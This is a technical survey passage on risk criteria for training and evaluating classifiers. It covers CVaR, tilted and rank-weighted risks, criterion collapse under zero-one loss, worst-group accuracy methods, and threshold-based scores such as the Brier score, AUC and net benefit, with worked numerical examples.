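A rank-weighted risk is a weighted sum of the sorted losses, with a fixed weight for each position. Liu and colleagues write the weight of the i-th smallest loss as g(1 − (i − 1)/n) − g(1 − i/n), where g rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. If g(x) = x, the risk is the mean loss, and if g(x) = min(x/α, 1), it is CVaR. If g(x) = 2x − x², the weights rise steadily with rank, and the risk is the expected value of the larger of two losses drawn at random.

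The table gives the weight, in percent, on each single case of predictor A, by the size of its loss.

| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| χ² limit of 0.375 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 35 |
| Tilted, γ = 0.2 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 50.1 |
| Tilted, γ = −0.2 | 12.9 | 10.5 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| Rank-weighted, g(x) = 2x − x² | 1 to 7 | 9 to 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |

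If the loss of 12 became 1,200, the weights for CVaR and the rank-weighted risk would stay the same, but the tilted risk with γ = 0.2 would put practically all its weight on that case. The tilted weights also depend on the unit of the loss, so a γ tuned for losses in euros is a hundred times too large for the same losses in cents.

CVaR is easier to train on than most rank-weighted risks. Liu and colleagues note that the general rank-weighted objective may not be convex even when every loss is. Their algorithm sorts the losses of the entire training set before each step, and they prove only that it approaches a point where the gradient is small.

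### Penalizing spread in both directions

CVaR and the tilted risk with positive γ react strongly to unusually high losses and hardly at all to unusually low ones. Holland (2023), in *Flexible risk design using bi-directional dispersion*, traces this to a shared form, the minimum over q of q + E[φ(L − q)]. For CVaR, φ(x) is max(x, 0)/α, and for the tilted risk it is (e^(γx) − 1)/γ. Neither function ever decreases. Holland's threshold risks, or T-risks, replace φ with a function ρ that grows in both directions away from zero:

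ηq + E[ρ(L − q)],

where η is a weight that the user sets. With ρ(x) = x²/2, η = 1 and the best q, this is the mean plus half the variance, apart from a constant. A slower-growing choice such as ρ(x) = log(1 + x²/2) limits the influence of extremes on either side. (If η isn't zero, the user then has to fix q in advance, because the minimum over q would be minus infinity.)

If we subtract the mean of 2 from each of A's losses and then reverse all the signs, the long tail points down. The reversal cuts the CVaR at 0.2 from 5.5 to 2 but leaves the mean plus half the variance at 6.

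Unusually low losses can be a problem when the loss has no lower limit. Some classification losses keep falling as the classifier becomes more confident, so training can push the parameters toward infinity. Holland tested a T-risk with such losses on 500 simulated points, with 95% of them in one class and 5% of the labels flipped. The error rate became low and stable, and the parameters stayed small. This is weak evidence of good performance on new data, because Holland chose the settings for each criterion by their final error on the training set. T-risks can also violate monotonicity, as the mean plus standard deviation does.

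Minimizing the mean plus standard deviation may still work well in practice. Holland (2023), in *Robust variance-regularized risk minimization with concomitant scaling*, minimizes a version that grows more slowly than a square for extreme losses. The method reportedly matches or beats CVaR and distributionally robust training on a variety of data sets, although its objective is not convex.

### How much data the tail needs

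With 1,000 training cases and α = 0.01, ten cases determine the tail average. A model can fit those ten closely and still do badly on the next ten.

Liu and colleagues bound this error by estimating, for each model, the share of losses at or below every possible value. They show that with enough data, all these estimates are within some ε of the truth for every model at once. If losses lie between 0 and D, the estimated mean is then off by at most Dε and the estimated CVaR by at most Dε/α. The same ε covers every criterion that changes at a limited rate with the shares, so an analyst can compare many models under many criteria on one data set without needing more data for each criterion. In one comparison, five ImageNet classifiers had accuracies between 69.0% and 69.8%. Four had an average loss between 1.25 and 1.36, while the fifth, Inception, had an average loss of 1.83 and a far higher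 variance.

At α = 0.05, this bound is 20 times as wide for CVaR as for the mean, so the same guarantee requires 400 times as many cases. For bounded, convex losses, the corrected algorithm of Levy and colleagues needs only about 1/α times as many cases as average-loss training, here 20 times, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

Tail training is most attractive when losses have no useful upper bound, but it needs more data in that case. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* assumes only that the average of L^(1+λ) is finite for some λ between 0 and 1. The error in CVaR then shrinks like n^(−λ/(1+λ))/α, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as much data when λ is 1 and eight times as much when λ is ½. A matching lower bound, including the full factor 1/α, rules out a faster rate without stronger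 assumptions.

### When one case decides which model wins

Predictor C has a loss of 3 on every case, so its CVaR at 0.2 is also 3. Predictor A has a CVaR of 7.5, so C is better by this measure. Without the one case where A's loss is 12, A's CVaR over the remaining nine cases drops to 2.56, and A is better. A has the lower mean loss with or without that case.

The heavy-tail analysis proves that this can happen even with large samples. It constructs a loss distribution and two models, one of which has a strictly lower true CVaR. With probability at least about n^(−λ), up to a constant and logarithmic factors, changing a single training observation can flip the algorithm's choice between them. For λ = ½ and n = 10,000, n^(−λ) is 1%, and the logarithmic factor reduces it to about 0.01%. The proof shows that such a pair of models exists, but how often real models come this close to a flip would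 have to be measured.

Average-loss training has the same instability to a lesser degree, although the paper presents it as something that average-loss training lacks. A single loss of about size n shifts an average of n losses by a constant amount, and with tails this heavy, such a loss also appears with probability of about n^(−λ). CVaR divides by αn, so a loss of about αn is enough. If the chance of a loss above z falls like z^(−1.5), then at α = 0.05 a loss large enough to cause this shift is about 90 times as likely under CVaR as under the mean.

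The cut-off can also be unstable. At α = 0.1, every q from 3 to 12 minimizes G for predictor A, because no loss lies between those values. A slight change in the data can move the best cut-off from one end of the gap to the other.

### Experiments on graded losses

Experiments with graded losses are the fairest test of tail training, because with the zero-one loss, tail training often leaves the chosen classifier unchanged. Mandi and colleagues studied models that predict quantities, such as travel times, that a solver uses to choose a route. The loss on each case is the regret, which is how much worse the chosen route is than the best route for that day.

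Training on the tail of regret can lead to a different choice from training on the tail of cost. In one example, route A always takes 30 minutes, while route B takes 40 minutes on nine days in ten and 5 minutes on the tenth. Over the worst tenth of days, A's average travel time is 30 minutes and B's is 40, so A looks safer. But over its worst tenth of days, A's regret is 25 minutes, because B would have taken only 5, while B's regret is only 10.

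For the main tests, Mandi and colleagues generated data in which some options were good on average and occasionally very bad. Certain road segments, for instance, cost a tenth of the normal amount 80% of the time and three times the normal amount otherwise. Each model trained on 800 cases, with 200 more for tuning and 1,000 for testing, and the whole procedure ran five times. The results are average regret over the worst tenth of test cases:

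| Task | Trained on squared error of predicted costs | Trained on average regret | Trained on tail regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 5.36 | 11.04 | 4.99 |
| Knapsack (choosing items under a weight limit) | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.18 |
| Portfolio | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Tail training produced less than half the tail regret of average-regret training on the first two tasks. It beat plain squared error by much less. On shortest path the difference was 0.37, which is less than the standard deviation across the five runs (0.83 for squared error and 0.63 for tail training). On the standard versions of the same benchmarks, where options with good averages also have good tails, tail training and average-regret training tied, with 0.38 each on shortest path and 1.61 each on knapsack. On a scheduling task with electricity prices, tail training had about 1% less tail regret than average-regret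 training on the original data, and 3% to 5% less after the researchers added uneven tails.

Mandi and colleagues report only tail figures, so their experiments don't show how much the improvement raised average regret. Curi and colleagues measured both tail and average loss on six regression data sets, three real and three synthetic, with α = 0.01. Their adaptive sampler had a CVaR comparable to or better than those of average-loss training, the basic cut-off method and a smoothed version of that method. Its average loss was the second lowest of the four.

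## When does changing the criterion leave the learned classifier unchanged?

Developers usually test a classifier by its accuracy, which is one minus the average zero-one loss. With that loss, replacing the average with a tail criterion rarely changes which classifier is best. The classifier with the fewest errors also has the lowest CVaR, quantile and tilted risk. Holland (2024) calls this criterion collapse in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*.

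### CVaR of the zero-one loss

Let e be a classifier's error rate. If e is at least α, errors fill the whole tail (the worst fraction α of cases), so the CVaR is 1. If e is below α, the tail contains every error, and these make up a share e/α of it. The rest of the tail consists of correct answers with a loss of 0. So

CVaR = min(1, e/α).

The right-hand side never falls as e rises, so a classifier with the lowest error rate minimizes the CVaR at every α. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves this and a partial converse, that if the lowest error rate in the class is below α, only classifiers with that error rate minimize the CVaR.

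Suppose two classifiers have error rates of 10% and 12%. At α = 0.2 their CVaRs are 0.5 and 0.6, so their ranking is the same as by error rate. At α = 0.05 both have a CVaR of 1, and so does a classifier that is wrong half the time. Once the tail fraction α is no larger than the lowest attainable error rate, every classifier has the same CVaR.

### Other criteria that collapse

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already found the same effect in distributionally robust optimization. They studied sets of distributions within a fixed f-divergence of the training distribution. The f-divergences are a family of distance measures that includes the χ² measure from the previous section. Every error has the same loss, so the worst-case distribution raises the weight of all errors by the same factor, and the average loss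 under that distribution is the total weight on errors. For an error rate e and a χ² limit of 0.375, that total is e + √(0.75 · e(1 − e)), which gives 0.36 for the first classifier and 0.40 for the second. The worst-case loss ranks classifiers by error rate as long as it is below 1. In this example it reaches 1 at an error rate of 4/7, and all classifiers with higher error rates tie.

Holland extends the result to quantiles. The quantile of a zero-one loss at level β is 0 if the error rate e is at most 1 − β, and 1 otherwise. The most accurate classifier therefore always has the lowest quantile, but many others usually have the same one. Our two classifiers both have a quantile of 0 at β = 0.8 and 1 at β = 0.95. Their quantiles differ only when β is above 0.88 and at most 0.90.

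Holland also covers every criterion of the form that CVaR and the tilted risk share, the minimum over q of q + E[φ(L − q)]. With a zero-one loss, the expression inside the minimum is

q + φ(−q) + e · (φ(1 − q) − φ(−q)).

If φ never decreases, the factor that multiplies e is never negative, so raising e can't lower the expression for any q, or the minimum over q. If φ is strictly increasing, as it is for the tilted risk with positive γ, the criterion strictly increases with e, and its minimizers are exactly the classifiers with the fewest errors. With γ = 1, the two classifiers score 0.159 and 0.187. For CVaR, φ is flat below zero, which allows the ties.

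The reason is that the error rate e determines the whole distribution of a zero-one loss. In the first section, different criteria ranked predictors A and B differently because A had more small losses than B and also more very large ones. This can't happen with zero-one losses, because the loss of the classifier with the lower error rate is at least as likely to stay within any limit. Any criterion that favors lower losses must therefore rank that classifier first or tied for first.

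A criterion that doesn't reward lower losses can select a worse classifier. The variance of a zero-one loss is e(1 − e), where e is the error rate. This is 0.09 at an error rate of 10% and 0.0475 at 95%, so minimizing the variance favors the classifier that is nearly always wrong. Metrics such as F1 also change which classifier is best, because they count false positives and false negatives separately.

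Hu and colleagues point out that collapse also affects tuning, since a developer who chooses settings by worst-case zero-one loss will end up with those that give the lowest ordinary error rate.

### Training on cross-entropy

The zero-one loss has no useful gradient, so developers train on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. The most common one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy is a graded loss, so changing the criterion can again change the learned classifier. The table adds numbers to an example of Holland's with only two yes/no classifiers to choose from.

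| | Probability of the correct label, and loss, on 90% of cases | The same on the other 10% | Mean loss | CVaR at 0.1 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.88 (0.13) | 0.02 (4.02) | 0.52 | 4.02 | 10% |
| Classifier 2 | 0.12 (2.13) | 0.98 (0.02) | 1.92 | 2.13 | 90% |

Classifier 2 has the lower CVaR although it is wrong nine times out of ten, because its wrong answers are less confident.

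This reversal depends on having few classifiers to choose from. If the model can represent any scoring rule, much of the family collapses again. Holland proves this for yes/no classification with the usual convex surrogates and any φ that is convex, smooth and strictly increasing. At the best q, the criterion is an ordinary average of the transformed loss q + φ(ℓ − q), which is also a valid surrogate. A fully flexible model can minimize that average separately for each input, and the best score for an input always predicts its more likely label. So someone who trains on the tilted risk to trade some accuracy for fairness may still get the most accurate classifier, given a flexible model and enough data.

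CVaR is outside this theorem because its φ has a flat part. If α is 0.05 and the labels of 5% of the cases are fair coin tosses, the lowest possible CVaR is log 2, about 0.69. A model that gives every case a probability of one half attains it. The most accurate classifier, with suitable probabilities, attains it too, so the criterion doesn't distinguish the two.

For limited models and finite data, Hu and colleagues prove a weaker result: any point to which training on an f-divergence worst case converges is one to which ordinary average-loss training with a steeper surrogate could also converge. The result holds for models that output a single score, including neural networks. A steeper surrogate grows faster on badly wrong cases, so it is more sensitive to outliers, but training with it still targets accuracy on the training distribution. In their experiments with linear models, worst-case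 training had a higher test error than ERM on all eight data sets, with gaps from 0.1 points on census data to 5.6 points on satellite images.

### Models that fit every training case

Large neural networks can often fit every training case almost perfectly. The mean, the CVaR and the maximum of the training loss are then all close to zero, whichever one the developer minimized.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the resulting models can be nearly identical as well. In a linear model with squared error, each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the parameters. If the model has more parameters than cases and the inputs are linearly independent, these steps can reach only one parameter vector that fits every case. Any weighting scheme that drives the training loss to zero, like ERM, must therefore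 converge to that vector. To illustrate this, the researchers trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, equal weighting of the two digits and a method that keeps raising the weight of the worse digit all converged to the same parameters.

A similar result provably holds for very wide neural networks trained on squared error. When a linear classifier is trained with logistic loss, its parameters grow without limit, but their direction, and therefore the decision boundary, converges to the same limit under all the weighting schemes covered. A penalty on large parameters makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. The theory assumes that training continues until the model fits the training data, so it doesn't rule out gains from stopping early.

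### Aiming for a target loss

Some training methods use a criterion that can rise when losses fall. Flooding minimizes the distance between the average training loss and a target τ, so it takes ordinary gradient steps when the average is above τ and reversed steps when it is below. A softer version, SoftAD, minimizes the average of √((ℓ − τ)² + 1) − 1, where ℓ is the loss on a single case, which pulls each case's loss toward τ.

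Holland proves that such criteria can avoid collapse. If some classifier makes no errors, there is a target τ at which no error-free classifier is optimal. The logistic loss, which is the yes/no form of cross-entropy, illustrates the proof for SoftAD. An error-free classifier has a loss of at most 0.69 on every case. If τ is 1.31, a model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.27 on every case hits the target exactly, although all its answers are wrong. The theorem shows that the minimizer can change, but it doesn't show that the new one is better.

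The experiments are more encouraging for these methods. Holland trained image classifiers from scratch on the standard data sets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, FashionMNIST and SVHN, with cross-entropy as the base loss. Holland gave each method ten candidate settings and five runs, and chose the setting with the best validation accuracy.

Test accuracy was essentially the same for all the methods. The best setting for the tilted risk was γ = 0, which is plain ERM, in every run on every data set. The χ²-type worst-case criterion also reduced to ERM in every run on CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST. For CVaR, the chosen tails were wide, averaging between 54% and 86% of the cases. Flooding and SoftAD had a much lower average cross-entropy on test data than the other methods, and SoftAD also kept the model's parameters small. The settings were chosen by accuracy, which favors ERM, so the experiment can't show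 how the tail criteria would affect the tail of the cross-entropy.

### Picking a classifier at random

In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai and colleagues avoid collapse by training several classifiers and picking one at random for each case. The loss on a case is then the probability of a wrong answer, which can be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose five classifiers are each right 90% of the time, and at least four of them are right on every case. Half the cases have an error probability of 0.2 and the other half have 0. The average error is still 10%, but the CVaR at 0.1 is 0.2, compared with 1 for a single classifier with 90% accuracy. A random mixture never has a higher CVaR than a single classifier with the same average error.

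This gain exists only if we average over the random pick before taking the tail. The outcomes are still 0 or 1, and one in ten is still an error, so their pooled CVaR at 0.1 is 1, as before. The mixture's benefit is that no case is certain to get a wrong answer. In this example, a majority vote would do even better because it would always be right. Randomizing has an advantage on cases that most of the classifiers get wrong, because a majority vote always fails on those.

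The training algorithm uses boosting, a technique that builds classifiers one after another and gives more weight to cases that earlier ones got wrong:

1. Give all n training cases equal weight.
2. Train a classifier on the weighted cases.
3. Multiply the weight of each case it gets wrong by e^η, where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T classifiers.
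5. On validation data, find the probabilities of picking each classifier that give the lowest CVaR at the chosen α.

Only the last step, a linear program, depends on α. If each classifier has a weighted error of at most g in its own round and η is suitable, then picking one of the T classifiers uniformly at random gives the wrong answer with probability at most g + √(ln n/(2T)) on every training case. With n = 50,000, the second term is 0.23 after 100 rounds and 0.10 after 500.

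Zhai and colleagues tested the method on criminal records, celebrity photos and the two CIFAR image sets, with 50 or 100 classifiers and five runs each. For small α, the mixture had a much lower test CVaR than a single classifier trained by ERM. For large α, the two were nearly equal, because the linear program put almost all the probability on the first classifier. Improving the tail reduced accuracy on the majority of cases. Training 30 classifiers took three to six times as long as training one, and adding more improved the results slowly.

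They also warn that people could exploit a randomized model by using it repeatedly. If one classifier in five would wrongly approve a credit application, and each attempt gets a fresh random pick, an applicant who tries ten times has an 89% chance of being approved at least once.

### Accuracy on the worst subgroup

Criteria can also rank classifiers differently on accuracy if they apply to groups instead of single cases, because a group's error rate can take values between 0 and 1, unlike the error on a single case. Hu and colleagues restricted the worst-case distribution to reweighting whole groups, such as the classes in the data. On a letter-recognition task, this cut the error rate under the worst reweighting of the classes from 36.6% with ERM to 22.5%, but raised the ordinary error rate from 14.3% to 19.3%.

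That method needs a group label for every training case. CVaR training doesn't, and it limits the average loss of any group that is large enough. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) tests how well this works in practice. It also introduces JTT, which trains an ordinary model briefly, then trains a second model with extra weight on the training cases the first got wrong. The paper compares CVaR training and JTT with ERM and with group DRO, which uses group labels to minimize the loss of the worst group. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

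| Task | ERM | CVaR training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water or land bird (Waterbirds) | 72.6 | 75.9 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Blond or not (CelebA) | 47.2 | 64.4 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| Relation between two sentences (MultiNLI) | 67.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 57.4 | 60.5 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

CVaR training gained more than 17 points on CelebA, but average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.5%. On the other three tasks it gained about three points or less.

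The cases with the highest loss often came from outside the worst group. On Waterbirds, the worst group was waterbirds photographed on land, about 1% of the training data. These birds made up 19% of the cases that JTT gave extra weight to, but only 1% to 10% of the CVaR tail, which kept changing during training. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when Liu and colleagues made it update its list of misclassified cases every 10 passes over the data, and 88.6% when it updated every 50.

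The gains also depended on tuning with group labels on validation data. When the researchers tuned CVaR training for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.0% on Waterbirds and 36.1% on CelebA, well below ERM's in the table.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, later compared 20 algorithms, including CVaR training and JTT, on 12 data sets, training more than 10,000 models. The algorithms improved worst-group accuracy for some kinds of difference between training and test data but not for others. Tuning by accuracy on the worst class, which needs no group labels, worked surprisingly well. The researchers also found a tradeoff between worst-group accuracy and other measures, such as worst-case precision, so a method that looks best on the worst group can look worse on another test. (Precision is the share of the cases given a label that really have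 it.)

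## How should a classifier be scored when decisions use a threshold?

The zero-one loss counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, but often one is much worse. An unnecessary colonoscopy exposes a healthy patient to a small risk of bleeding, while a missed cancer can be fatal. A doctor with a predicted probability of cancer therefore has to decide how high it must be to justify a colonoscopy.

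### The threshold that follows from the costs

Suppose a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, each compared with the right decision on the same case. If the case is positive with probability p, acting costs (1 − p)F on average and not acting costs pM. Acting is cheaper when p is above

c = F/(F + M).

A threshold of 0.1 thus means that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, cite published values for the colon example: −100 for a missed cancer, −11 for a detected one, −1 for a needless examination and 0 for a healthy patient left alone. A miss costs 89 more than detection, and a false alarm costs 1, so c is 1/90, or about 1.1%. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace the formula to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. With equal costs,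 c is 1/2 and accuracy is a suitable score. (F1 has a different best threshold, which doesn't come from fixed costs.)

Dividing both losses by F + M gives a false alarm a loss of c and a miss a loss of 1 − c. The expected loss is then c(1 − p) from acting and (1 − c)p from not acting. The first minus the second is c − p, so the regret of a wrong decision is |p − c|.

A prediction error therefore matters only if the prediction and the true probability are on opposite sides of the threshold c. At c = 0.1, predicting 0.90 for a case with a true probability of 0.11 does no harm, but predicting 0.12 when the true probability is 0.05 causes a regret of 0.05.

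### A better Brier score and worse decisions

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better. Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups, with true probabilities of 0.05 and 0.45, and two models make these predictions:

| | Prediction for group 1 (true 0.05) | Prediction for group 2 (true 0.45) | Brier score | Regret at c = 0.1 | Regret at c = 0.35 |
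|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.150 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.159 | 0 | 0.05 |

A has the better Brier score because its one error is smaller. But at c = 0.1, A's error causes needless action on all of group 1, with a regret of 0.05 on half the population. B's larger error does no harm, because 0.30 and 0.45 are both above 0.1. At c = 0.35, only B's error does harm.

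### Brier score and log loss as averages over thresholds

The Brier score ranks A first because it combines the regrets at all thresholds c. If a case has true probability p and the model predicts s, the decision is wrong exactly when c lies between p and s, and the regret is then |p − c|. This regret grows from 0 to |s − p| as c moves from p to s, so its graph is a triangle with base and height |s − p|. The regret averaged over all c from 0 to 1 is the triangle's area, (s − p)²/2.

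The expected Brier score of the same case is p(1 − p) + (s − p)². No model can avoid the first term. The second is the excess over a perfect forecast of p, and it equals twice the average regret. Averaged over the two groups, the excess is 0.00245 for A and 0.01125 for B.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, present the theorem in terms of total cost, measured against a classifier that always knows the outcome. That version follows from the same triangle with p set to 0 or 1. (They state it without the factor of two, although their proof contains it. The factor doesn't affect rankings.)

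Log loss, the cross-entropy of the previous section, averages the same costs with weight 1/(c(1 − c)). In a negative case, a prediction of s causes a false alarm at every threshold c below s, and each false alarm costs c. Multiplying that cost by the weight gives 1/(1 − c), and integrating from 0 to s gives −log(1 − s), the log loss of that case. The weight is 4 at c = 0.5, about 11 at c = 0.1 and about 101 at c = 0.01, so log loss is better suited to problems in which one type of error is far worse than the other. B's excess is 4.6 times A's under the Brier score but only 1.7 times under log loss, because A's error affects only thresholds between 0.05 and 0.12, where the log loss weight is high.

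*Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) notes that a guarantee on the Brier score covers a cost drawn uniformly at random, whereas a decision-maker typically faces one particular tradeoff. The score still limits regret at each threshold, because regret at any c is at most the average of |s − p|, which is at most the square root of the excess Brier score. For A this bound is 0.049, about twice its actual regret at c = 0.1. An excess of 0.0001 would guarantee a regret of at most 0.01 at every threshold.

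### Area under the ROC curve

The ROC curve plots the share of positive cases a model catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. It depends only on how the model ranks the cases. A and B both rank group 2 above group 1, so both have an AUC of 0.767, as would a model that predicted the true probabilities.

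The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that AUC is also an average over thresholds, but that the model determines which thresholds count. The result holds for calibrated models, meaning that, for example, 20% of the cases with a prediction of 0.2 turn out positive. Let π be the share of positive cases and K(c) the average cost per case at threshold c. Then

AUC = 1 − K̄/(2π(1 − π)),

where K̄ is the average of K(c) with c drawn from the model's own predictions.

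In the example π is 0.25. A model with the true probabilities predicts 0.05 and 0.45 equally often. Its costs at these thresholds are 0.0375 and 0.1375, which average 0.0875, so its AUC is 1 − 0.0875/0.375 = 0.767. A cruder model that predicts 0.25 for everyone is also calibrated, but the AUC counts its cost only at c = 0.25, where it is 0.1875, giving an AUC of 0.5. The AUC therefore evaluates the two models at different misclassification costs, even though the harm of missing a cancer, for example, doesn't depend on which model a hospital uses. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) likens this to letting the choice of measuring instrument depend on the object being measured.

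Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of c for all models. *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) explains that the H measure averages the cost at the best threshold for each c. It therefore ignores miscalibration that changing the threshold can fix, so A and B would also have equal H measures. Hand first suggested a distribution that peaks at c = 1/2, and the 2012 paper replaced that distribution with one that depends on the class proportions.

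Defenders of AUC reply that it has a consistent meaning under a different rule for setting the threshold. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Technical Note*, let the cost of errors determine the share of cases to act on, which is 1 − c in the notation used here. The expected loss, averaged uniformly over c, is then a linear function of AUC. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) objects that the H measure's own distributional assumptions are arbitrary.

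The reply shows that AUC can be coherent, but the rule it needs is odd for decisions about individual patients. At c = 0.1, a doctor following it would treat 90% of patients, however few were ill. Flores and colleagues consider AUC more appropriate when places are limited and their number is not yet known. If the number is known to be K, a model that fills the places with T of the P positive cases causes K − T false alarms and P − T misses. Weighting each false alarm by c and each miss by 1 − c gives a total loss of cK + (1 − c)P − T, so the best model is the one that finds the most positives, whatever c is.

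### Net benefit and decision curves

In medicine, researchers often report net benefit at a threshold c:

NB(c) = TP/n − (c/(1 − c)) · FP/n,

where TP and FP count true and false positives among n patients. It gives one point for each sick patient treated and subtracts the harm of false alarms in the same unit. At c = 0.1, model B treats only group 2. It finds 22.5 sick people per 100 and raises 27.5 false alarms, each worth a ninth of a true positive, so its net benefit is 0.194. Model A treats everyone and scores 0.167. The gap of 0.028 is the regret gap of 0.025 divided by 1 − c. It is worth as much as finding 2.8 more sick people per 100 with no extra false alarms.

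A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, together with the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. A model is useful only at thresholds where it beats both. At c = 0.1, model A does exactly as well as treating everyone, so it isn't useful there.

Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, compare decision curves, which plot net benefit, with Brier curves, which show the loss at each threshold c that the Brier score averages over all thresholds. At any one threshold, the same model is better on both curves. Averages over several thresholds can rank models differently, because net benefit fixes the value of a true positive at 1 and lets the penalty for a false positive grow without limit as c approaches 1, while the Brier curve fixes the sum of the penalties for a false positive and a false negative.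 Millard and colleagues advise against averaging either curve unless its assumptions about these penalties fit the problem.

Net benefit is also hard to compare between populations. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a perfect classifier's score is the share of patients who are ill, rather than 1.

### Scores for a plausible range of thresholds

Flores and colleagues used a language model to identify the metrics reported for yes/no classifiers in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy appeared in about 56% of the relevant papers at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and 61% at FAccT, which covers fairness. At CHIL, a health conference, 79% reported AUC and 34% accuracy. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score or log loss. A second, stronger model produced the same pattern, but the researchers checked only a few papers by hand, so the percentages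 are approximate.

Some researchers argue that the Brier score suits most real decisions better than accuracy or AUC, because those decisions are made separately for each case and it is uncertain exactly how bad each kind of error is. Some medical statisticians disagree. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (2017), Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued that the score can favor a test that rarely raises false alarms when doctors need one that rarely misses a case.

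The solution of Flores and colleagues is to average only over thresholds that someone might use. If these run from a to b, the average cost is

(1/(2(b − a))) · { E[(y − clip(s))²] − E[(y − clip(y))²] },

where y is the outcome and clip moves any number below a up to a and any number above b down to b. This takes two ordinary Brier calculations. For thresholds between 0.05 and 0.20, the predictions for group 2 become 0.20 under both models, so B's error there disappears. A's average regret is 0.008 and B's is 0. The restricted score also can't detect a wrong prediction if both it and the truth lie beyond the same end of the range, so it is no guide to decisions that need other thresholds.

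Flores and colleagues repeated the simulation behind the 2017 criticism, in which a fifth of the patients are ill. These are four of its eight strategies:

| Strategy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score restricted to 5–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with few misses | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Test with few false alarms | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
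| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The test with few false alarms has the best ordinary Brier score, while the test with few misses has the best restricted score and the best net benefit at a 5% threshold. These last two measures rate treating everyone differently, and treating everyone does much worse at a 20% threshold than at 5%.

Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer on real data. Recommended risk thresholds for the preventive drug tamoxifen run from 1.66% to 3%. The model they tuned for a 2% threshold had the worst overall Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the other three. But its Brier score and log loss restricted to thresholds between 1.66% and 3% were about a fifth lower than those of the others.

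### Thresholds for miscalibrated predictions

The formula for c assumes that a predicted 10% means a 10% chance. In the two-group example, a user who knows that A's prediction of 0.12 means a 0.05 chance can raise A's threshold to, say, 0.2 and have no regret at c = 0.1. Moving the threshold this way is equivalent to correcting the predictions first.

Correcting predicted probabilities can make a large difference. *Cite What You Explore* (2026) tested three models that use a language model to predict eight diseases. Before correction, their Brier scores were worse than those from always predicting each disease's frequency. After correction on validation data, all three had a higher net benefit at every threshold tested than reviewing every patient.

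Sometimes users know roughly how large the errors might be but not their direction. For this case, Rothblum and Yona look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose c is 0.05 and the true frequency at any predicted level may differ from the prediction by up to α = 0.08. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.03 then has a true risk between 0 and 0.11. Withholding treatment could cause a regret of up to 0.06, while treating could cause at most 0.05, so treatment is the safer choice. The two worst cases are equal at a prediction of 0.02, so that is the best threshold.

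In general, the threshold is 2c − α when c is between α/2 and α, and 0 when c is below α/2. When c is between α and 1 − α, the threshold stays at c because the prediction can be too high or too low by the same amount. Above 1 − α, the rule is mirrored. If α limits only the average calibration error, individual predictions can be much further off, and the threshold in the same example falls to 0.

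Rothblum and Yona tested these thresholds on a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury, using trial data on 2,159 patients. The model was less well calibrated for patients who had lacked oxygen. At some values of c, using the model for these patients was worse than treating everyone or no one. The adjusted threshold for average error with α = 0.2 practically eliminated this harm. Adjusted thresholds also helped when the training set was small. With more training data, a large α greatly reduced net benefit, so the method works well only if α is close to the real error.

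### Choosing the predictor and the threshold together

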